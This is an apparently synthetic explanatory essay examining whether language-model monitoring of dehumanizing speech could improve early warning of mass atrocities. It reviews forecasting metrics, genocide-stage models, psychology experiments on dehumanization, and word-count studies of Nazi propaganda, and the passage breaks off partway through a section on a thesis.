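# Can AI monitoring of dehumanizing speech improve early warning of mass atrocities?

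## Early warning, dehumanizing speech and the case for monitoring it

Early warning of mass atrocities means estimating where large-scale violence against civilians may begin, early enough for someone to act. Governments, the United Nations and a few research projects do this with country statistics, expert assessments and reports from people in the country. Dehumanizing speech denies a group human qualities, for example by calling its members vermin, and genocide scholars have counted it among the warning signs since the 1980s. Monitoring it across a whole country used to take teams of listeners and readers. Language models can now sort very many posts and broadcast transcripts in many languages, and researchers have proposed using them to monitor dehumanizing speech. Whether that would improve forecasts or mainly add false alarms depends a good deal on what forecasters are trying to predict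 and which speech they count.

### What forecasters try to predict

A mass atrocity is large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians. The term has no formal legal definition, but it usually covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing, according to the Early Warning Project, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's forecasting programme. Atrocities mostly happen during armed conflicts but are distinct from them. State/USAID's *Atrocity Assessment Framework* (2015) makes this point for American officials who might otherwise rely on ordinary conflict analysis.

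Forecasters need events they can count, and most count mass killings. The Early Warning Project records a mass killing when an armed group, such as an army, militia or rebel force, deliberately causes the deaths of at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group in its own country within a year. Deaths from forced starvation or forced relocation count too, if the perpetrators could have expected them. The victims may share a religion, party, class or home region. Genocide is a poor target for a statistical model, partly because its legal definition depends on the perpetrators' intent and partly because there are so few cases. The Early Warning Project's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* compares training a model on so few events to making out a pointillist painting from a handful of dots.

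An onset is the start of a new episode of mass killing. The Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings Through 2023* lists one in Burkina Faso, where non-state armed groups killed civilians they took for government supporters. The list excludes killings across borders, such as Russian forces' attacks on civilians in Ukraine, because the project's staff think they can forecast domestic cases more reliably. A program that tracked dehumanizing speech about Ukrainians on Russian television could therefore warn of a real danger and get no credit for it when tested against this list.

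### Slow risk and fast escalation

A structural model makes forecasts from country data that change slowly. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group sponsored by the US government, has used population size, infant mortality, a score for how democratic the country is, and investment as a share of the economy. Most of these figures are published once a year and change little. As a result, the models help identify where mass killings might begin, but not when. According to *Triggers for Mass Killing* (Valentino, 2016), very few begin in countries that the models rate as safe, but countries with high risk ratings keep them for years, usually without a mass killing beginning.

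The United Nations (2016) makes a similar distinction in its *Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes*, a checklist of 14 risk factors. Some are structural, such as weak state institutions. Others are events or changes that make a general risk more immediate, and these include most of the entries on speech. The framework lists a rise in inflammatory rhetoric or hate speech among the signs of preparation, and acts of incitement or hate propaganda among the possible triggers. Warning systems in use cover this whole range. *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022) applies the term "early warning" both to ten-year statistical forecasts made in distant capitals and to text messages sent in real time by people in danger. Speech data arrive daily, so if they improve warning, they probably do so over short periods, where structural models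 are weakest.

### Four overlapping kinds of speech

Hate speech is the widest class. It attacks people for their group identity, though laws differ on which groups and attacks count. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research organisation founded by the human rights scholar Susan Benesch, points out that "I hate you" is not hate speech, because it doesn't refer to a group. A post that calls all members of a religion thieves would qualify, even though it does not dehumanize them.

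Dehumanizing speech portrays people as less than human. Before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, extremist media of the Hutu majority called the Tutsi minority cockroaches. Khmer Rouge propaganda in Cambodia called the regime's enemies microbes. Speech can also dehumanize without naming an animal. In 2017 the Brazilian politician Jair Bolsonaro gave a black man's weight in *arrobas*, a unit Brazilians use mainly for cattle.

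Dangerous speech is Benesch's term for any expression that can raise the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against another group. The test is the likely effect on listeners, and neither hatred nor dehumanization has to be present. US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) gives the example of a false rumour that a rival group is about to attack. People may pass it on out of honest fear, and it can still make killing look like self-defence. The Dangerous Speech Project treats dehumanization as one common hallmark of such speech, neither necessary nor sufficient. (Some genocide scholars prefer a narrower sign, toxification, which means portraying a group as a lethal threat that must be removed.)

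Incitement is a legal category. The 1948 Genocide Convention makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" a crime, and a court has to establish what a particular speaker meant and did. In November 1992, the Rwandan politician Léon Mugesera told a Hutu audience that their enemies wanted only to exterminate them. Canada's Supreme Court later found reasonable grounds to believe that this speech was incitement to genocide, and a Rwandan court sentenced him to life in prison. These rulings came too late to serve as a warning. To warn in time, monitors have to use looser categories than courts do and accept more mistakes.

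### Why speech became a warning sign

Much of the idea goes back to Gregory Stanton, founding president of the campaign group Genocide Watch. In 1987 he developed a model of genocide from cases such as the Holocaust and the Armenian and Cambodian genocides, and he presented it to the US State Department in 1996. The model had eight stages then and has had ten since 2012. Perpetrator Studies Network's *The Ten Stages of Genocide* (2023) lists them as classification, symbolization, discrimination, dehumanization, organization, polarization, preparation, persecution, extermination and denial. Genocide Watch says dehumanization matters because it "overcomes the normal human revulsion against murder".

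Stanton describes the stages as processes that overlap and run at the same time, like nested Russian dolls with classification at the centre, and he rejects reading them as a timetable. An analyst who finds a burst of vermin metaphors therefore cannot conclude that a country has reached stage four and has four more to pass through before extermination begins. Speech is also part of other stages. Preparation, the seventh, includes spreading fear of the victims and presenting the coming violence as self-defence or counterterrorism, and a program trained only on animal comparisons would miss most of that.

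Interviewed by Angwin (2023) for *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech*, Benesch recalled that leaders' language in the months and years before mass violence was so similar from case to case that they might all have gone to "some horrible school". She reasoned that if such language consistently came before violence, it could at least serve as a warning signal. Her framework for judging a particular example has five parts: speaker, audience, message, context and medium. Someone applying it asks whether the listeners trust or follow the speaker, whether they are already frightened or aggrieved, and whether the message carries a hallmark such as dehumanization or an accusation that the other side is planning a massacre. They also ask whether the groups have fought before or the law already treats one of them as inferior, and whether the medium spreads the message widely or makes people readier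 to believe it. The Dangerous Speech Project requires only two of these parts in every case, an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience, so even an anonymous leaflet can be dangerous.

So no list of forbidden words can reliably identify dehumanizing speech. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reprints two test sentences, "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." A filter that searches for "queer" treats them alike, though only the first is an insult. A filter can also miss dehumanizing speech that uses only ordinary words. Radio broadcasts around Kenya's election of December 2007 urged Kalenjin people to "clear the weeds", meaning their Kikuyu neighbours, but the same phrase could be ordinary farming advice. A language model does better than a word list because it takes in the surrounding sentences. But the text often doesn't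 reveal a speaker's standing or a village's memory of the last round of killing, which is why Buerger and Benesch (2024), in *Dangerous Speech as an Atrocity Early Warning Indicator*, insist on deep knowledge of the local setting and want to train civil society groups and embassy staff to supply it.

### From a post to a warning

Proposals to automate this monitoring usually don't explain how the system would work. In *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes*, D'Alessandra and Gildea suggest that the UN add a section on detection to its checklist, including the use of technology to monitor dehumanizing speech by officials and armed groups. Milard and Smith (2021), in *How AI can either exacerbate or prevent genocides*, relate similar ideas to Stanton's stages. A working system would need about seven steps, illustrated below with an invented case.

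Suppose a small team wants to monitor speech in a country with three main languages. Each week it collects 100,000 public posts and radio transcripts, but it can't reach private messages or village meetings. The team then translates the material or uses a model that handles the languages directly. In Kenya, Kalenjin speakers called Kikuyu people *madoadoa*, which a literal translator would render as "spots", missing the threat. Then a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, marks each item as dehumanizing or not.

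*The Rhetoric of Atrocity*, a thesis on tweets, uses ten finer categories drawn from legal scholarship on atrocity speech. Members of the Tigrayan diaspora who rated some of the tweets reacted most strongly to direct calls for violence and to dehumanizing metaphors, and fairly mildly to economic insults. That might be a reason to give some categories more weight, but the raters belonged to the targeted community, and their alarm is different from the effect on people who might join an attack.

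Next the team combines the results into an index, the share of items flagged. It uses a share because a raw count would rise whenever more people went online. Suppose the classifier flags 600 items, or six in every thousand. The team compares this with a baseline from the past year, when the share averaged four per thousand and seldom passed five. Six is unusual, so the system sends an alert. A threshold of five would catch more real escalations, but it would also trigger more alerts over elections and football riots. An analyst who knows the country then has to find out what drove the rise, because people also repeat a slur when they condemn it.

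The last step is response, which the software does not ensure. In the collection by Zapata and colleagues, Chiara De Franco of the University of Southern Denmark argues that a warning is an attempt to persuade officials, and may have to overturn their long-held beliefs about a country or their own national interest. Quscondy Abdulshafi of Freedom House adds in the same collection that prevention is harder where the authorities themselves encourage the violence.

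### How to tell whether the warnings are any good

Imagine that the system has run in many countries for several years and has issued 20 alerts. Mass killings began after four of them, and the other 16 were false alarms. One more mass killing began without an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, here 4 out of 20, or 20 per cent. Recall is the share of mass killings that were preceded by an alert, here 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent.

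Precision and recall can measure both how well a classifier identifies dehumanizing posts and how well the alerts built on it predict atrocities, and the two uses are easily confused. A classifier may identify such posts almost perfectly while its alerts have no predictive value, because dehumanizing speech is common in peaceful years.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks countries by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen country shortly before an onset than to a randomly chosen country with no onset ahead. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. AUC does not account for how rare onsets are, so a model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms.

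Lead time is the interval between the warning and the violence. Mugesera spoke 17 months before the genocide began, which would have been ample. But the Dangerous Speech Project finds that dangerous speech is easiest to recognise just before violence, when speakers openly call for it. Months or years earlier it tends to be coded and ambiguous, so the most useful warnings are likely to depend on the texts that are hardest to classify.

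Finally, added signal is the improvement in a forecast from including a new indicator alongside those already in the model. If dehumanizing speech rises mainly in poor, populous countries with a recent civil war, it duplicates information already in the structural model. The fair test is to compare forecasts made with and without the speech data, on cases that weren't used to build the model.

### Predicting is not the same as causing

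Valentino's study of mass killings illustrates how a common trigger can be a poor predictor, although it covers events other than speech. He examined the 32 state-led mass killings that began from 1990 onward and found that large protests triggered a quarter of them, and first rebel attacks or coup attempts another quarter. Protests took place in 53 per cent of the years just before a mass killing, but also in 40 per cent of a sample of high-risk years that did not come just before one. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a sign appears before atrocities than in their absence, is about 1.3. For first attacks and coup attempts, the figures were 50 and 10 per cent, a ratio of five. These ratios are rough because the comparison sample had only ten country-years, but the logic holds. Although protests did provoke some governments into mass killing, they happen too often elsewhere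 to give much warning.

Valentino's ten types of trigger do not include speech, but this is only weak evidence against speech as a warning sign. He looked mainly for events outside the rulers' control, so a president's own campaign of vilification would not have qualified.

Dehumanizing speech could fail as a warning sign, as protests do, if it moves some people to violence but is too common to identify the dangerous cases. It could also predict violence without causing it, for example if a government that had already decided to kill ordered its radio stations to prepare the public, and the broadcasts changed nobody's mind. Genocide Watch wants hate radio stations shut down, which makes sense only if the broadcasts do some of the harm. Monitoring requires only that the broadcasts correlate with later violence, but closing the stations would remove that signal.

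Stanton's and Benesch's cases cannot establish how strong that correlation is, because both scholars started from violence that had happened and looked back at what came before. This method can show that dehumanizing speech usually precedes atrocities, but not how often the same speech leads to nothing. The United Nations concedes that many societies with some of its risk factors have had no atrocities. Benesch's 2014 working paper, *Countering Dangerous Speech*, named Nigeria, Myanmar, Egypt and Greece as countries at risk of collective violence where such speech was rife. Three years later Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya and drove hundreds of thousands more out of the country, but Greece has had no mass killing.

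## Experiments and surveys on dehumanization and support for violence

Stanton and Benesch worked backwards from past atrocities. Psychologists have mostly studied people who have never killed anyone, asking whether those who regard a group as less than human are more willing to see it harmed. This lets them compare people who dehumanize with people who don't, which histories of genocide rarely allow. But the studies measure opinions and imagined choices, which are very different from mass killing.

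### Moral disengagement

Much of this research tests an idea that the social psychologists Herbert Kelman and Albert Bandura developed in the 1970s: dehumanization helps ordinary people overcome their reluctance to hurt someone face to face. Kelman thought that it strips victims of their individual identity and of any connection with the perpetrator, while Bandura thought that it places them outside the circle of people to whom moral rules apply. In both accounts, someone who has stopped crediting the victims with thoughts and feelings has less guilt and sympathy to overcome. This process, which psychologists call moral disengagement, weakens restraint but doesn't supply a motive to kill, which has to come from elsewhere, such as orders, fear or greed.

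In an early test published in 1975, Bandura and two colleagues had volunteers play the part of teachers and set the strength of supposed electric shocks for groups of learners. The volunteers chose stronger shocks for a group that the experimenter had described as an animalistic, rotten bunch. However, Enock and Over (2023) point out in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* that the volunteers heard another group praised as perceptive and understanding, so the praise may have produced the difference. "Rotten" is also an insult that fits a human being, so the volunteers may simply have disliked the group more. Later researchers have had the same trouble telling dehumanization from dislike.

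### The Ascent of Man scale

For years most psychologists studied subtle dehumanization, such as whether people think foreigners feel nostalgia as deeply as they do. In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) asked people about dehumanization directly. Respondents saw five silhouettes, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how "evolved" they considered the average member of a group. The dehumanization score is the respondent's rating of their own group minus their rating of the other group.

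In a sample of 172 Americans recruited online, the average rating was 10.6 points lower for Arabs than for Americans, and 14 points lower for Muslims. Europeans and Japanese people were rated about the same as Americans. Another 96 people gave nearly the same ratings without seeing the instructions, which could have encouraged low ratings by saying that some people "seem no different than lower animals".

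The researchers used the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 to test whether scores change with events. Americans rated Arabs 10.8 points below themselves two months before the bombing, 15.6 points below immediately after it, and 10.1 points below six months later. Each survey sampled different people, and the survey date accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation between respondents. The gap widened more because respondents rated Americans higher than because they rated Arabs lower, so some of the increase may have been solidarity with Boston. However, respondents who blamed Islamic terrorism did rate Arabs lower.

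People with high scores on the Ascent scale wanted harsher policies. After the bombing, Kteily and colleagues showed respondents a tweet that called for Muslims to be wiped off the planet. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on the scale agreed with the tweet about half a standard deviation more, with the subtler measures of dehumanization held constant. In Britain, they surveyed 128 non-Muslims within five days of the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby by two Muslim converts. Respondents rated Muslims an average of 21 points below the British, and those with wider gaps more strongly supported drone strikes and harsh punishment for the suspects. A representative sample of 906 Hungarians rated Roma 29 points below Hungarians. Those with high scores wanted to spend less on integrating the Roma and were more supportive of discrimination against them in schools, jobs and housing.

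These results pose a problem for early warning. In Boston the scores rose after violence and soon fell, so the change was a reaction, though it could still have fed retaliation. The Hungarian gap was the widest, yet no mass killing of Roma followed. Beyond Conflict's *A New Approach to Target Dehumanization* reports that people significantly dehumanized at least one group in every cultural context that this peacebuilding organisation and its scientific partners surveyed. Forecasters would therefore need a separate baseline for each country.

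### Violence for gain and violence as punishment

If dehumanization works by removing moral objections to violence, it should matter only when people feel that the violence is wrong, but many killers believe that their victims deserve it. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, therefore distinguished between harming people as a means to something else, such as money, and harming them as punishment. They expected dehumanization to encourage only the first, because punishment makes little sense unless the victim can suffer and understand why. They defined dehumanization narrowly, as failing to see someone as having a mind that can plan, feel pain, love and hate.

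In the first of five online experiments with Americans, 187 people took part. Those who attributed less of a mind to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Views about the minds of murderers and enemy soldiers were unrelated to support for executing or killing them (0.01). The second experiment asked 101 people about military drone strikes. When the question mentioned Iraqi civilians dying as collateral damage, people who saw less humanity in those civilians approved of the strikes more (0.34). When it mentioned dead Islamic State terrorists, the relationship disappeared.

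Correlations like these can't show that dehumanization causes anything, so the third experiment varied the description of the victim. In it, 363 people imagined breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that the victim was a man, while others read that he was John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious, imaginative and insecure. On a seven-point scale, willingness to do it for money averaged 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. When the motive was punishment, the description made no difference (4.04 and 4.13).

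This is weaker support than it looks. The theory requires the description to matter more when the motive is money than when it is punishment, and the direct test of that difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086). The experiment also tested the absence of humanizing detail, by calling someone "a man", rather than the effect of calling him a cockroach, so it provides little evidence about propaganda.

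The last two experiments tested the reverse, whether imagining harm changes how human the victim seems. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 rated the stranger as less human than people who imagined no harm, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Imagining the same jab as a punishment for cruelty had no such effect. When the cruel stranger was asleep, and so already seemed to have less of a mind, people who imagined the punishment rated the stranger as more human. Rai and colleagues conclude that comparing Jews to rats may have dulled the German public's sympathy more than it fueled Nazi officials' hatred. If so, forecasters would learn more from dehumanizing speech about whether bystanders will object than about whether anyone is planning to kill.

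Other psychologists dispute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) notes that the experiments tested only the denial of mind, and that studies with other measures link dehumanization to both kinds of violence. The disagreement may come partly from differences between the questionnaires. Rai and colleagues asked about people's capacity to plan and suffer. A respondent can believe that a murderer does both like anyone else and still put murderers near the ape end of the Ascent scale.

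### Dehumanization or dislike?

People who call a group subhuman usually dislike it too, so a low rating on the Ascent scale might only be a strong expression of dislike. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae et al., 2025) tested whether dehumanization predicts support for violence beyond what dislike predicts. This meta-analysis combined 120 samples from existing studies, totaling 128,022 people. Support for violence had a correlation of 0.35 with dehumanization and 0.16 with dislike. In a model that included both, the coefficient was 0.30 for dehumanization and close to zero for dislike.

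Landry and colleagues acknowledge that dehumanization and dislike were not compared on equal terms. Most of the studies measured dislike as cold feelings on a thermometer scale, which turned out to be the measure of dislike most weakly linked to support for violence. Openly prejudiced attitudes had a correlation of 0.33 with support for violence, almost as high as dehumanization. Nearly all the data also came from the United States, Britain and Germany.

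So the team ran seven new surveys, with 3,773 people in all, and also asked about hatred, anger, contempt and disgust, and about whether the other group was immoral or stupid. Americans gave their views on Islamic terrorists, Russian soldiers and paedophiles. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other in late 2023, Israelis and Palestinians a month after Hamas's attack of 7 October, and Hindus and Muslims in India in 2024. The questions about violence were extreme, and included whether respondents agreed that "we should kill all" of the other side. Dehumanization predicted support for violence in all seven samples after controlling for the various kinds of dislike, with coefficients from 0.14 among Hindus to 0.40 among Ukrainians. The American result, 0.36, is hard to reconcile with Rai and colleagues' theory, since terrorists and paedophiles are people whom respondents would want to punish.

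Because critics say that such answers are only metaphors, the researchers asked the 1,180 people who had placed the other group at 70 or below on the Ascent scale whether they meant it literally. Fifty-nine per cent said they did, and 41 per cent said they meant it figuratively. Those who meant it literally supported violence more, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, than those who meant it figuratively but had similar scores and similar dislike of the group. A program that monitors posts can't ask the writers which they meant.

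Survey figures from the war in Ukraine give a reason to doubt forecasts based on such attitudes. Some 71 per cent of Ukrainians placed Russians at 70 or below. Only 15 per cent of Russians placed Ukrainians that low, although Russia had invaded and its forces were attacking Ukrainian civilians. Some Russians may have hidden their views from a wartime pollster. Even so, a forecaster who ranked the two countries by public dehumanization would have judged Ukraine the greater danger to civilians. People who have been attacked have good reason to think badly of their attackers, so a survey or a count of hateful posts will capture their anger as well as any preparation for an attack.

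Landry and colleagues also ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Some read an article and watched a video in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse about the invasion, and the rest saw nothing. The material reduced dehumanization of Russian soldiers by about half a standard deviation. Support for war crimes against them fell by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.4 of a standard deviation. But the material also reduced every kind of dislike, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of dehumanization. The researchers' statistical analysis attributed the largest share of the effect to reduced dehumanization, but they measured attitudes only once, after the material, so they can't be sure which attitude changed first. Humanizing stories may lower support for violence, but the experiment does not show how much dehumanizing speech raises it.

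### What animal slurs do to readers

Enock and Over tested dehumanizing speech itself on 208 people in Britain, who read about two invented political parties in a southern European country. For each party, participants read ten quotations from members of the public, most of them critical. For one party, seven of the quotations also contained an animal slur, such as "they are vermin" or "those rats". The researchers switched the parties and sentences around between participants so that only the slurs differed systematically.

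Participants then rated how willing they would be to sign a petition to dissolve each party or protest against it, and how severely they would restrict its funding and social media use. On a scale of 0 to 100, these answers averaged 58.2 for the party with the slurs and 47.3 for the other, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Seven insults from strangers produced this difference, even though participants had first heard of the party less than ten minutes earlier.

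The slurs made the party seem less likeable but not less human, at least on the measure that Enock and Over used. Participants rated both parties similarly on traits that people think of as uniquely human, which included "cultured" and "knowledgeable" as well as "corrupt" and "arrogant". But they rated the party's members lower on good traits and higher on bad ones, whether or not animals share those traits. The more a participant's opinion of the party's character dropped, the more harm they endorsed, and this accounted for about half of the variation in the effect. Changes in perceived humanity accounted for almost none. A second experiment, which measured emotions instead of character traits, had similar results.

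This experiment is the most relevant of the group to monitoring because it tests the effects of written words. But restricting a party's funding is a very mild harm. The other party was criticized without slurs, so the design can't show whether "rats" does more damage than "crooks" or "traitors" would have. If it doesn't, monitors have no special reason to count animal words.

### Human vices, false humans and killing that comes first

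The psychologist Harriet Over, co-author of the slur experiments, doubts that dehumanization explains much about violence between groups. Propagandists also call their victims criminals, enemies and traitors, words that only make sense for human beings. They compare people they approve of to other species too. *Der Giftpilz*, a Nazi children's book, compares good people to good mushrooms and bad people to poisonous ones. Over thinks animal slurs are mostly one of several ways to make people hate a group.

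The behaviour of perpetrators raises a similar problem, which philosophers call the paradox of dehumanization. Nazis humiliated Jews and made a show of punishing them, which suggests that they still saw their victims as human. *Challenging the concept of dehumanization*, published by the Danish Institute for International Studies, presents work on the camps by Johannes Lang that supports this reading. Lang argues that guards' face-to-face violence was often a way to extend their own sense of power, although it looked like an attempt to erase the victims' humanity.

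Defenders of the theory have several answers. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks that perpetrators see their victims as human and subhuman at once. Nour Kteily and Alexander Landry, who each led one of the large studies described above, treat humanity as a matter of degree. On their view, a Nazi could believe that Jews were intelligent but lacked the moral character he thought a full human being needed.

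Ben Phillips, another philosopher, argues that people have two concepts of being human, a biological one and a normative one in which a "true" human is deeply committed to good values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his evidence that people tend to agree that serial killers are human biologically but not "true humans". On this account, Over's best evidence would point to dehumanization, because Nazis who called Jews deceitful and criminal were denying that Jews were human in the normative sense. The slur experiments would fit as well, because a party that loses good traits and gains bad ones moves further from true humanity. But dehumanization would then be hard to distinguish from a very low opinion of someone's morals, and a monitoring program would have to treat a great deal of ordinary abuse as dehumanizing.

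Aliza Luft, a sociologist who studies the Rwandan genocide, raises a different objection, about timing. In a 2019 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Luft argues that dehumanization more often results from taking part in killing than precedes it. Participants described vomiting, shaking and nightmares after their first killings. With repetition the horror faded, and they came to see their victims differently. Propaganda could help them along by giving them a story in which the killing was right. If Luft is correct, private dehumanization is a poor predictor of when mass killing will begin, though a rise in it among fighters might show that killing already under way is likely to continue.

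Luft still thinks that public speech matters, even when it persuades nobody, because people learn from it what their neighbours believe. Luft cites an experiment in Rwanda after the genocide, in which some people heard a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others heard one about health. The reconciliation drama did not change listeners' own beliefs, but it changed what they thought other people believed, and they altered their behaviour to fit. Hate propaganda may work the same way and keep people who disagree with it quiet.

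### From attitudes to mass killing

Landry and colleagues measured support for violence rather than violence itself, which they call a key limitation. Survey respondents take no risk, receive no orders and have no victim. Rai and colleagues, for example, paid participants 25 cents each to imagine breaking a thumb. Better laboratory work is unlikely to remove this limitation, because experiments on people's readiness to kill would be unethical.

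Accounts of real perpetrators suggest that the gap is wide. Luft cites the historian Christopher Browning's conclusion that peer pressure and obedience, more than any deep antisemitism, moved the middle-aged German police who murdered at least 83,000 Jews in Poland. In Rwanda, according to the political scientist Scott Straus, many killers joined in after leaders or groups approached them on roads or at home. Neither kind of pressure exists in an online questionnaire. A mass killing also requires far fewer people than a national survey represents, so a government with a loyal army can begin one while most of the public feels no special contempt for the victims.

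The attitude studies are good evidence that, within a country, people who dehumanize a group are more likely to say they would accept violence against it, and dislike alone does not seem to explain this. The studies are not evidence that killing will start in the country with the highest average level of dehumanization. To test that, researchers would have to track dehumanization in many countries over time and compare it with what happened next.

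They do offer guidance on what to listen for, although the theories disagree about it.

| Account | What the speech does | Speech to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disengagement (Kelman, Bandura) | Releases inhibitions in people who might take part | Comparisons with animals or objects, and denials that victims think or feel |
| Rai and colleagues | Makes bystanders indifferent, while moral outrage drives the attackers | Talk of victims as a cost or an obstacle; separately, accusations of guilt and demands for punishment |
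| Over | Makes the group hated | Accusations of crime, treachery or corruption, as well as animal slurs |
| Phillips | Denies that the group is truly human in a moral sense | Claims that the group is evil or deceitful by nature |
| Luft | Shows people which views are safe to express, and later justifies killing | Who says such things in public, and whether anyone of similar standing objects |

A classifier that detects only animal comparisons would best suit the theory of moral disengagement. Adding accusations of treason or corruption would catch more of the speech that worries Over and Phillips, but it would also flag much ordinary election campaigning. Luft's account depends on who has stayed silent and on the speaker's standing, which monitors often can't learn from the text.

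## Propaganda before and during past atrocities

Surveys record what people say they would accept, while propaganda from countries where mass killing happened is closer to what a monitoring program would analyze. It also has dates, so researchers can check whether dehumanizing language increased before the killing or only during it. Historians have quoted such language for decades, but only a few researchers have counted it, mostly in texts from Nazi Germany.

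### Counting words in Nazi propaganda

*Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) tested two competing views of the Holocaust. One is that propaganda prepares people for murder through moral disengagement, which predicts that words about what Jews felt and thought became rarer as the Holocaust approached. The other is that denying that victims have minds matters little, which predicts no consistent trend. The texts came from the German Propaganda Archive, which holds English translations of Nazi speeches, posters, pamphlets and articles. One member of the team, who did not yet know the research questions, read every document and copied out the passages about Jews. The final set had 57,011 words from 140 pieces of propaganda, dated between November 1927 and April 1945.

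A program then searched these passages for the 326 terms in the Mind Perception Dictionary. Some, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", describe experience, the capacity to feel. Others, such as "plan" and "think", describe agency, the capacity to think and act on purpose. For each month with at least 100 words of text, the program calculated the percentage of words of each type. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text.

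The researchers dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces in Belarus and Lithuania went from limited shootings to murdering Jewish civilians indiscriminately. They used a segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the months before a chosen date and another to the months after it:

y_t = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·event_t + b₃·(months since the event) + e_t

Here y_t is the percentage of experience or agency words in month t, b₀ is the starting level, and b₁ is the slope before July 1941. The variable event_t is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards, so b₂ measures any sudden jump. b₃ measures any change in the slope, and e_t is random variation. The team ran the same analysis on passages from the same documents that did not refer to Jews, to check whether Nazi writing had changed in general.

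| Percentage points | Passages about Jews | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Experience words: monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.004 | +0.01 |
| Experience words: jump in July 1941 | +0.32 (not significant) | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Experience words: change in monthly trend | +0.009 (not significant) | −0.02 |
| Agency words: monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.002 (not significant) | +0.01 |
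| Agency words: jump in July 1941 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Agency words: change in monthly trend | +0.01 (p = 0.064) | −0.02 |

Words that attributed feelings to Jews became rarer before the Holocaust, while words for feelings became more common in the other passages. Words for negative emotions showed no trend, so the decline was probably not just a sign of growing hostility. But the decline was small, at about 0.65 words per hundred over more than 13 years, or six words in a month with the average amount of text. The statistical evidence is also weak (p = 0.032). The researchers had two main outcomes and did not adjust for testing both, and a simple adjustment would have made this result non-significant.

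Agency words became more common after July 1941, but the increase was almost the same in passages that had nothing to do with Jews, so much of it may reflect a general change in wartime writing. The specific words used in passages about Jews are more informative. "Plans", "evil" and "sadistic" became more common after the killing began, and "love" and "honor" became less common. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists were demonizing Jews as capable plotters without morals, perhaps to help the men who were shooting civilians justify it to themselves. A program that looked only for denials of mind would have found no increase as the genocide began.

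The missing months are a serious problem. The team had no usable text for 81 per cent of the months before July 1941, compared with 44 per cent afterwards. The decline is therefore based on 30 months scattered over more than 13 years, and a few unusual early documents could have skewed the trend. The gaps were not random either, because the archive holds what one specialist collected and translated. The researchers call their results "suggestive rather than conclusive".

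The Holocaust is a single case, so even with a complete archive, any measure that fell steadily in Germany between 1927 and 1941 would appear to lead up to it. A slow, steady decline also has no turning point, so someone tracking it in 1935 would have had no particular reason either to raise the alarm that year or to wait.

### The moral vocabulary of the same texts

In *The (moral) language of hate*, Kennedy, Golazizian and colleagues (2023) took 264 speeches and articles from the same archive, dated 1933 to 1945, added Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and compared sentences about Jews with sentences about Germans. They scored each sentence on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The scores came from word embeddings, which represent words as points in space, with similarly used words close together. A sentence scored high on purity, for example, if its words lay near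 a list of purity words. Trained readers rated 1,000 passages by hand, and their ratings correlated with the scores.

Sentences about Jews scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on purity and 0.23 standard deviations lower on care than sentences about Germans. Sentences about Germans scored higher on fairness, loyalty and authority. Nazi texts as a whole used more moral language than Wikipedia articles on related subjects.

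This supports the view of Harriet Over and others that propagandists present persecution as right, as well as dehumanizing its victims. A classifier trained on dehumanizing sentences would miss much of the moral language, which praised Germans or complained of wrongs done to them. But the differences are small, and the study did not compare texts from before and after the killing began, so it gives no information about timing.

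Quoted views can also distort the scores. One of the sentences about Jews that scored highest on fairness called for legal guarantees against discrimination, presumably an opponent's view that the Nazi writer was attacking. In a second study, Kennedy and colleagues found that slurs in 25 languages were associated mainly with loyalty, though there were large differences between languages. A program tuned to Nazi talk of purity might therefore do poorly elsewhere.

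### Vermin, disease and self-defence

In *'A Terrible War of Defence'*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Owen (2021) examined speeches, newspapers, broadcasts and court records from Nazi Germany, Rwanda and the Serbian side of the wars in Yugoslavia. Owen distinguishes two uses of dehumanizing speech. "Legitimising" dehumanization compares people to livestock or objects, which makes killing them easier. "Motivational" dehumanization portrays people as vermin, poison or disease, which gives a reason to kill them.

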